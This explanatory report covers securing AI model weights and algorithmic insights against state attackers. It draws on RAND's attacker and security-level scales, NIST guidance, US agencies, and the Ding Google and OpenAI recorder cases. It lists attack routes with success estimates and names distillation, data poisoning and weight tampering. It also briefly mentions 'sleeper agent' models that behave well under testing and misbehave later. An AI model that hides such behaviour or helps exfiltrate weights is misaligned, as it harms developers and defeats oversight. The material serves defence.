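# Protecting AI training clusters from theft by foreign states: what governments and developers can do

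## What an AI training cluster holds, and which agencies help to protect it

An AI training cluster is a large group of networked computer chips, with attached storage, on which a company trains an AI model. It may fill one data center or several. Training produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that hold the model's abilities. Anyone who copies that file can run the model on other machines without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Security specialists call this kind of copying exfiltration, which means moving protected information out of the place where it belongs.

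Stealing a model is economically attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. RAND (2024), a US policy research organization, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for running a large model. Training costs have grown since then. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), puts the growth in computing power used to train leading models at roughly fivefold a year.

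### Inside the cluster

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs. Each accelerator has very fast memory in the same package. Short links join the accelerators within a rack, and a high-speed network joins the racks, so that tens of thousands of chips can work on one job. The storage zone holds the training data and the saved models. Users, administrators and outside requests come in through the access zone, and staff configure and monitor the whole system from the management zone.

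Weights are found in more than one of these zones. During training they sit in the accelerators' memory and change with every step. Hardware in a cluster of this size fails daily and sometimes hourly, so the training software regularly saves checkpoints, copies from which it can restart the run. A long run can leave many checkpoints in storage, and the late ones are nearly finished models. Once training ends, the developer loads the final weights onto the machines that answer users' questions, which may be in other buildings. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, use inside the company, public service over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises.

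Encryption only partly protects model weights. A company can encrypt them on disk, but ordinary hardware has to decrypt them in memory to compute with them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory during processing, so that even the people who run the machine cannot read it.

Those people often work for other companies. Many developers rent their computing from a cloud company, which creates what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "trust dilemma". The model's owner wants to keep the weights safe from everyone else in the building, the operator worries about malicious code from its customers, and the customers want their own data kept private. The operator in turn depends on the suppliers of servers, chips and network gear, and on whoever writes the firmware, low-level software that runs beneath the operating system and can survive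 a wiped disk. Most servers also carry a small extra processor that lets administrators restart and reconfigure the machine remotely, and an intruder who takes it over gets the same powers. Contractors also come and go, and Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders too, since agents act on their own with access that somebody gave them.

The draft, dated July 2026, covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling and staff to separate work. According to the draft, there are no established standards for AI data center security yet.

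### What a thief could take

The most obvious target for theft is the model weights. The other major target is algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to design and train models, such as a better way to clean data, a more efficient architecture, or a training trick. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Source code, like the weights, is a set of files, but it is far smaller, and developers keep copies on their working machines. It also records many of the algorithmic insights in exact, usable form.

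These targets differ most in size. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out takes about 44 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second, but less than half an hour at 10 gigabits per second, a speed available at large data centers. The size of the weights therefore protects them only where someone limits or monitors outgoing data. Guo and Tomlinson mention egress limits, which cap how much data may leave in a given time, as an option for high-security sites.

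A cap on network traffic won't stop insights from leaking. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit in a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop in 2025 observed that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company can confine its weights to a few guarded servers, but it can't confine what its researchers know in the same way, because they need that knowledge to do their jobs.

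Whether stolen weights or stolen insights do more harm depends on the thief. Stolen weights can be used at once, without further research. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train models. A large state with its own AI industry could use the insight directly, while a criminal gang would have to sell it to someone with those resources. Stolen weights also reveal some of the methods that produced them. RAND's 2024 study noted that a thief might infer a model's architecture, which is needed to run it, from the structure of the weights.

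### Distillation and sabotage

Distillation produces something like a stolen model without a break-in. The copier sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Guo and Tomlinson classify this as theft of intellectual property and point to cases that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has flagged. RAND's 2024 study lists it among the ways to go after model weights. But it requires different defenses, because no protected file leaves the building and so guards, locked racks and limits on outbound data do not prevent it. The useful defenses are logging queries and spotting customers who ask suspiciously many of them. The copy tends to be partial, since it can only imitate what the answers reveal.

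Distillation from outside also requires a model the copier can query, so an unreleased model is out of reach unless someone breaks in or recruits an insider. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from 2025, argues that these internal models are the real danger because a foreign developer who got hold of one could distill it at leisure into smaller and cheaper models. The piece is advocacy, but it is right that theft can lead to distillation.

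A saboteur changes the model instead of copying it, for example by planting corrupted examples in the training data. Saboteurs can also tamper with the weights, and Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attacks on GPU memory badly reduced a model's accuracy. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models, which behave well under testing and misbehave later. The same access may be equally useful for theft and sabotage. A developer who notices sabotage can go back to a clean checkpoint, but nobody can take back a stolen copy of the weights. The owner may never learn that the copy exists, since the original stays in place.

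### Three ways in

An access point is a way in for an attacker, and it helps to sort access points into physical, cyber and personnel.

Physical security covers buildings and equipment. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that gives its owner full remote control of the device it is connected to. A visitor who replaced the cable on an administrator's desk with this one would not have to defeat any network defenses from outside.

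Cyber attackers gain access through networks and software. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how the company designed its AI systems. Such a breach can do harm by exposing insights, even if the attacker never reaches the weights.

Personnel access creates an insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or helps someone else steal, by choice or under pressure. The simplest example is an engineer who can read checkpoints and takes a bribe to copy one.

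Real operations combine the three, and attackers can go through suppliers in any of them. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious component into the supply chain of PyTorch, a free software framework widely used by AI developers. Anyone who installed the affected version let the attackers in, even if their own security team made no mistakes.

### Why a state is a different kind of attacker

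Unlike criminals, who mostly go where money comes easily, a foreign intelligence service may want a particular model from a particular company, and it can wait. According to RAND's 2024 study, most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. The study sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defenses into five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5).

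States also have better tools, including zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. A criminal group may occasionally find or buy one, but the best-equipped states keep a supply. Once a state has paid for a flaw, staff and infrastructure, it can reuse them against other targets at little extra cost. This undermines the common practice of judging security by what a break-in would cost. Even if a flaw in a web browser sells for $500,000, an attack through the browser may cost far less for a state that already has the flaw.

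An intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or send its own candidate to apply for a job. It can tamper with hardware on its way to the data center, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that the rush for AI equipment has left that supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. Lack of money is rarely an obstacle. According to press reports that RAND collected, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and North Korea, though poor, spends perhaps $400 million to $800 million on its cyber forces.

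It is hard to know how often states use their best methods. National security experts told RAND that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, the public record understates the danger, and outsiders have to take many claims about it on trust.

### What the agencies can do

A private company can lock its doors, limit access and hire good security staff, but it cannot spy on a foreign intelligence service to learn its plans, arrest anyone, or put job applicants through a government security clearance on its own authority. The Cipher Brief concludes that AI companies cannot deal with state attackers alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue, more cautiously and more persuasively, that companies can manage the lower levels of protection themselves, but that some measures at the top two levels might be impossible without government help.

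An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order's definition covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term in an agency's name does not mean that the agency works on superhuman machines. Government websites still used both terms in December, according to Giella's (2026) *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

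The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, so it may know which methods foreign hackers are using before their targets do. Its AI unit, the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC), was called the AI Security Center until autumn 2026. On its web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the unit promises "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry. But the mission at the top of the page lists only national security systems and defense contractors, and a commercial training cluster may not fall into either category.

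The FBI handles counterintelligence inside the United States, which means finding and disrupting the work of foreign spies. It can warn a company about a suspicious approach to an employee, investigate the approach and make arrests. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and can have them all prioritize threats to AI developers. Its director, Jay Clayton, also leads the president's task force on AI.

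The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian organizations defend their networks, publishes guidance and receives incident reports. The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, which have long experience running supercomputers and protecting nuclear secrets. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* describes an executive order to combine the laboratories' data, computing and expertise. The department also supports a program that shares cyber threat information with electricity companies, and The Cipher Brief calls for a similar program for AI developers.

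NIST's AI center, known as CAISI until it became CAISSI in autumn 2026, is the agency's main contact with industry for testing and research on the most advanced models. It has strong technical staff, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, points out that no company has a legal duty to listen to it and that its British counterpart has almost six times the funding.

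On October 16, 2026, the NSA, CISA and NIST jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The agencies were mainly concerned with AI agents that exceed their instructions, but they also advised operators to closely watch any channel through which someone or something could copy model weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They asked companies to share what they learn from such incidents with the NIST and NSA centers.

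## RAND's study of how model weights could be stolen

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, May 2024) introduced the OC and SL scales because AI companies and policymakers had no common way to describe how well a company protected its models. Some companies had already promised stronger security for more dangerous models, often naming the kind of attacker they meant to keep out, but they had not worked out which security measures that would take. RAND tried to specify those measures.

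Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales in 2026, and that year's SL5 standard and the ratings of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security also use them. RAND's original study is fairly narrow, though. It covers theft of weights but not sabotage, and its advice is for companies rather than governments.

### Whom RAND asked

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Six were government national security staff who specialize in information security, and six came from the information security industry. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Four were independent AI experts who used to work at such companies, and the last two specialized in insider threats. The 18 current and former employees of AI companies would know how developers use weights, but most of them probably know less about what a foreign intelligence service can do.

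The researchers listed attack routes, which RAND calls attack vectors, and searched academic papers, government documents, security reports and news stories for a case of each being used against a real system. They kept a route if they found a case, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that such attacks had happened in secret. Several attacks specific to AI met the second criterion.

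The precedents RAND cited include the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had issued a fix more than two years earlier. RAND also cited masked thieves who raided a Chicago data center in 2007 as a precedent for armed break-ins, and the Myanmar army's move into the country's telecoms companies as a precedent for a military takeover. Very few of the precedents involve AI models. RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

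For each route, the experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed. RAND showed them its tentative numbers, collected corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. The published scores are rough, rounded averages. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so Nevo and colleagues describe the result as a "center of mass" of opinion. The researchers discarded an opinion only when the evidence flatly contradicted it, for example when someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

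### The five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
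| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

Attackers in the two state classes also have advantages that criminals can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Each class describes an operation rather than a country, so the same state can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimated that the leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

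OC3 groups unhappy researchers, who have almost no money or hacking skill but may already have access to the weights, with crime syndicates, which have the money and skill but have to break in. RAND put them together because defending against either costs about the same, although the defenses only partly overlap.

### How to read the feasibility table

The 38 routes fall into nine categories. Four involve ordinary computer security: running unauthorized code on the company's machines, obtaining passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software or working out the weights from a model's answers. The sixth includes wiretaps, ways into networks with no internet connection, and side channels,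 which are unintended signals, such as power use or timing, that reveal information about a computation. The last three are physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence, which here means bribing, blackmailing or planting people.

Each route has a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 percent, a 2 for 20 to 40 percent, a 3 for 40 to 60, a 4 for 60 to 80, and a 5 for anything above 80. These are eight of the 38 rows:

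| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking software that the company has failed to update | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting an existing flaw in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no internet connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
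| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One row of the study's table covers attacks through machine-learning software. Developers build models with a lot of shared software, some of which has flaws that an intruder can use. RAND estimates that an amateur who tries this has at most about a 20 percent chance of succeeding. The chance is 20 to 40 percent for a lone professional, 60 to 80 percent for a crime syndicate or an ordinary state operation, and more than 80 percent for a top-priority state operation. RAND (2024) used the same example in the press release for the study.

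The 80 percent in the last figure is the chance that an attack succeeds, and RAND counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. The chance of stealing the model can therefore be lower. If a theft takes five independent steps, and the thief gets one try at each with an 80 percent chance of success, the theft works only about a third of the time. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average tech company with only the everyday protections of SL1.

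The scores can also make a company feel too safe, because each one describes a single operation. Even a score of 1 gives little assurance to a company that many groups want to steal from. If ten independent operations each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent.

The table is most useful for showing which routes a company overlooks if it prepares only for criminals. Nine routes score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one of the state classes. The study's text gives the number as eight and its summary as "about a dozen", so the count is approximate. Six of the nine involve buildings or people: getting past physical access controls, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-ins, military takeover, planting a job candidate, and using leverage over the organization. A security team that has only dealt with hackers may have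 no experience of any of these six.

### What each security level adds

Each security level lists measures against the attacker class with the same number, and includes everything in the levels below it. RAND first put each defense into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it guards against, then revised the lists with the experts.

SL1 is roughly what a competent tech company does anyway. New employees get basic security training, and the weights are mostly stored in a cloud provider's guarded data centers. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, the company normally installs software updates within two weeks, and the system logs every account that opens the weights. According to RAND, these measures reliably stop only the most trivial attackers.

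SL2 mostly means applying well-known security measures everywhere. The company keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, and either blocks copies elsewhere or searches for them. Employees log in with physical security keys, and the security team tests them with fake phishing messages. Offices have cameras and guards, and the data center logs its visitors. An outside firm must try to break in before anyone may call the system secure. But SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

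SL3 is mainly meant to stop insiders. The company cuts the number of people with access to the weights, starts a program to spot insider threats, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Anyone walking from the street to the machines has to pass at least two locked doors or guard posts. Guards sweep the premises for intruders, perhaps hourly, and for hidden devices, perhaps monthly.

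The biggest change at SL3 is that even trusted researchers can no longer open the file of weights. They instead use software that runs the model on their input and returns the result. Flaws in the design of this software can be easy to miss. For example, a function that returns any single weight on request would let someone collect all of them by calling it enough times.

At SL4 the company builds protection at the critical points into hardware rather than trusting ordinary software. It isolates the stored weights, uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave, and adopts confidential computing. Nobody may bring a device near the machines that hold the weights, and the building has some protection against eavesdropping, including against the simplest ways of reading electromagnetic signals that leak from equipment. The company occasionally tests its employees' integrity, vets its investors,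 and lets the security team refuse other departments' requests for exceptions. It has four independent layers of defense, up from two at SL3, because a state may already have a way through some of them. All of these measures slow down research, and RAND's experts disagreed most about those with the largest effect.

A company at SL5 looks more like a secret government facility than a tech company. It supervises everyone who enters and protects its executives and the people who handle sensitive material. It disables most communication at the hardware level and inspects devices rigorously. Except for the copies that serve users, the weights are kept on a completely separate network. The model takes the same time to produce every answer, so attackers can't learn anything from its response times. Suppliers of hardware and software must be in-house or extremely reliable. The company also has eight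 independent layers of defense. If a critical system fails and fixing it would require plugging in an outside device, the system stays down.

Nobody could meet SL5 in 2024. RAND judged that existing products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND left ideas that needed new science off its list of security measures, but several items on the list still needed engineering work. Even confidential computing, an SL4 measure, was not ready for production use.

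Models that serve the public were the hardest to secure, because they have to be connected to millions of users and can't be kept on an isolated network. RAND suggested adapting the hardware security module, a device used in cryptography that holds an encryption key and uses it on request without releasing it. The AI version would hold the weights and answer queries without releasing them. RAND thought that developing and installing measures of this kind might take five years, and that the full set would probably require help from the national security agencies.

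### What companies could do within a year

RAND also picked out eight urgent measures that leading AI companies had not yet fully put in place:

- write a security plan aimed specifically at theft of the weights
- move all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access
- harden the software through which people use the weights
- start insider-threat programs
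- build several layers of defense, in case some fail
- hire outside red teams (groups that attack a system with permission) that can imitate the attackers in question
- adopt confidential computing

Nevo and colleagues wrote that companies could do most of this within about a year if they made it a priority, and that confidential computing would be harder than the rest. The press release overstated the study's finding by changing "most" to "all".

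Most of the measures on the list involve management rather than technology. For example, a developer can take access away from people who don't need it, although they may object. The experts disagreed about how far to cut access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better software can ease this disagreement, since a researcher who can run a model without being able to copy it is a much smaller risk.

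### Ideas are harder to guard than files

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the follow-up on algorithmic insights. It used a similar method with a smaller group of 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco. The experts judged on a yes-or-no scale whether each class of attacker could use a route and whether defenses could counter it. The researchers converted the answers to a five-point scale and compared the attack scores with the defense scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

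The follow-up lists 44 routes, most of them carried over from the first study. The six new ones are former employees, drawing people out in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning training data so that a model later gives up secrets. Apart from the last, these would be slow ways to steal a file of several terabytes, but they work well for an idea that takes a few sentences to explain. The experts thought even an amateur could exploit some routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Attackers need little skill in these cases because the company has made the mistake.

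Once a company confines its weights to servers, as SL2 requires, many attacks on laptops and phones are no longer much of a threat to the weights. Those attacks can still expose insights, because researchers need these on their work computers every day.

The main defense is therefore compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. ISL1 adds little to ordinary good practice. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it. ISL3 makes the compartments official, with lists of members and labels on documents, and bans personal devices from AI research. At ISL4, the company separates compartments with encryption, restricts foreign travel, requires employees to report relationships, and forbids AI coding assistants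 that run on outside machines. At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the top compartments or work remotely on the protected insights, and the company provides living quarters on site.

Few AI researchers seem likely to agree to live like that. More seriously, strict compartments prevent people from combining ideas from several areas, which AI research often requires. A company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights. Protecting insights more strongly than weights would make less sense, because stolen weights reveal some of the methods behind them.

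### How far to trust the scores

All of these numbers are expert judgments. No one has tested how often these thefts would succeed, and no one could test a military takeover. Judgment is a sensible substitute, but RAND's way of collecting it raises some doubts. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, so a given score may rest on a few people's views, and the table doesn't show how many experts contributed to each score or how much they disagreed. The experts also saw RAND's tentative scores before they gave feedback, which may have biased their answers towards those scores.

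The experts' opinions were fairly close on ordinary hacking and on attackers up to OC3, which matter least for this subject. They differed more on OC4 and OC5, and on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which are the methods that set a foreign state apart. They were also divided in the follow-up, where those from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential. The intelligence experts may have seen attacks that the others haven't, or they may just be used to working in such rooms, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

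The scores are also getting old. RAND marked seven rows as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. The worked example above is one of them, so its percentages, now more than two years old, are best read as a record of what experts believed in 2024.

RAND described its lists of measures for each security level as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so SL3 is not a certificate that a company can earn, and two companies could both claim it and mean different things. A company could adopt nearly every measure and still lose its weights through the one it skipped, because defenses against hackers don't stop a bribed employee. No one has shown by experiment that a system with all the SL3 measures stops OC3 attackers.

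The scales are still useful because they let an outsider ask a company which attackers it expects to stop and which of the listed measures it lacks. Before the scales existed, a company could say that it took security seriously without giving details.

### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

RAND's experts disagreed most sharply about defending against the most capable attackers, rated OC5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and some security specialists outside the study also deny that anyone can fully secure a system in use against a state.

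History supports the sceptics, since US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear program, Google and Microsoft all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Sceptics also distrust security levels, because a list of measures treats security as a matter of enforcing rules, and a good spy looks for what the rules don't cover. Finally, they argue that a business that needs its model online and its researchers productive will not accept full isolation or SL5's limits on suppliers, so it will adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The SL5 list may already hint at this, since it includes both a completely isolated network and strict limits on that network's external connections.

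People who defend the goal reply that they want theft to be likely to fail over a stated period, not to be impossible. One version of the goal is an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to get the weights within two years. RAND's own definition is similarly cautious. It says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

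This is a better way to state the goal, partly because a stolen model loses value over time. A thief who needs two years may get a model that newer ones have surpassed. But the claim has to specify the period, because a 20 percent chance of theft every two years adds up to about 67 percent over ten.

The restated goal may still be out of reach. Some sceptics reject even the two-year version for weights in daily use, and no public evidence supports the 80 percent figure. The sceptics may well be right about OC5, but even the leading states mount only a handful of operations at that level, compared with 100 or more at OC4. If a company could reach SL4, a foreign state would have to use one of those few operations to steal the model, and it might prefer to use it on something else.

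## The Google trade-secrets prosecution and the risk from insiders

RAND's scores are estimates, but one large theft from an AI developer has gone through a full criminal trial. Linwei Ding, a mid-level software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the systems on which the company trains its AI models. His job gave him access to the files. He would fall into RAND's OC3 class, which includes insiders.

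### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. He uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

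Prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets among these documents and sorted them into seven categories. The files described Google's TPUs, which are chips the company designs for AI work, and the machines it builds from TPUs and GPUs. They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Model weights were not one of the seven categories, and no public evidence suggests that Ding took any. The files would have helped someone build a training cluster, but that person would still have had to train a model on it. However, an expert witness for the defense told the jury it was "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system from the 105 documents.

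Google had guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins and software that monitored files leaving its network. It also restricted the documents to employees whose work involved them, but Ding was one of those employees. He pasted text and screenshots into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded the PDFs. According to The Wire China's report from the trial, a member of Google's security team testified that the pasting removed the authors' names and folder locations that the monitoring software needed to recognize a sensitive file.

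### How Google found out

On December 2, 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Google had missed his earlier uploads but noticed these. Some of the files contained information about employees, and the security team worried that he was planning to poach colleagues. An investigator called him by video on December 8. Ding said that he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case.

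By then Ding was running his own start-up in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and the earlier uploads were still in his first account. Google's logs had recorded those uploads, and investigators found them three weeks later when they searched his history, so they would probably have found them on December 8 if they had searched then.

Google also had an alarm for when an employee's badge and computer appeared to be in different places. Ding had asked an intern to scan his badge while he was away, and the intern did so on three days that December. The alarm should have caught the mismatch, but Google missed it. The intern testified that colleagues often swiped badges for one another after the company told everyone to return to the office.

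Someone outside Google exposed Ding around December 29, 2023, by telling the company that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before as its chief executive. Google suspended his network access that night. The next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of the PDF files from his laptop before the security team locked it. Google called in the FBI on January 5, 2024, and agents searched his home the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7.

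Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". His judgment is harsh, but Google's system is hard to defend because it missed a year of uploads and the company then needed a tip from a stranger.

### The verdict and the sentence

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of economic espionage but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

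On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report. The defense wanted three months of home confinement. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", in a remark quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, and said that the standard range of zero to six months was too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

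The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### What prosecutors proved about China

Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. When Ding tried to get the charges dismissed, Chhabria ruled that the foreign government doesn't have to sponsor the theft, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors therefore didn't need to show that Beijing had sent Ding, but the economic espionage charges still failed.

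Prosecutors did have evidence that Ding wanted to do business with the Chinese state. He applied to a government-backed talent program in Shanghai and wrote that he would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of international standard, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the January verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. He also discussed an investment with a state-owned company. But all of this happened in the last months of 2023, after he had copied the files between May 2022 and the following spring. Judge Chhabria would not infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, but the judge replied that they had never presented that download to the jury as a theft.

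In the acquittal order, Chhabria also found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the trade secrets to anyone.

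On October 19, 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up program MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but prosecutors allege that Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of his company. The government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, so they add little to what the trial established about the Chinese state.

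The case is better evidence of how easily an insider can copy files than of how states recruit insiders. Ding boasted of his Google experience on a public stage, under his own name. An employee working for a competent intelligence service would presumably be more careful, and we can learn little about uncaught insiders from cases that end in court.

### The recorder at OpenAI

A more recent case may involve a foreign state, but the allegations are so far unproven. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It had been there for about two days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, near the room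 on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, but did not charge him with spying. They later told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Prosecutors left open whether he had wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. His lawyers said he was working towards US citizenship and was not a flight risk. A judge ordered him held on October 19, but he was out on bond by November 25, according to Combs (2026), *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

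OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had stolen source code, model weights or customer data, according to HuffPost Greece's *ΗΠΑ*. If the charges are true, the recorder was meant to capture executives' conversations, which no control on files would protect.

States recruit employees of American technology companies. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform. Prosecutors haven't proved anything similar in the Google or OpenAI case.

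### What a counterintelligence playbook contains

A counterintelligence playbook is a company's written plan for preventing and responding to this kind of theft. The company should start by identifying its most sensitive roles. Its security team lists what a spy would want, such as finished weights, late checkpoints, training code and unpublished methods, and works out who could copy, alter or describe each item. Job titles are a poor guide to who has access. Ding was a mid-level engineer, and a vice president may have less access than a system administrator or a contractor at the cloud company. The team should also include cleaners and executive assistants if they enter rooms where people discuss secrets.

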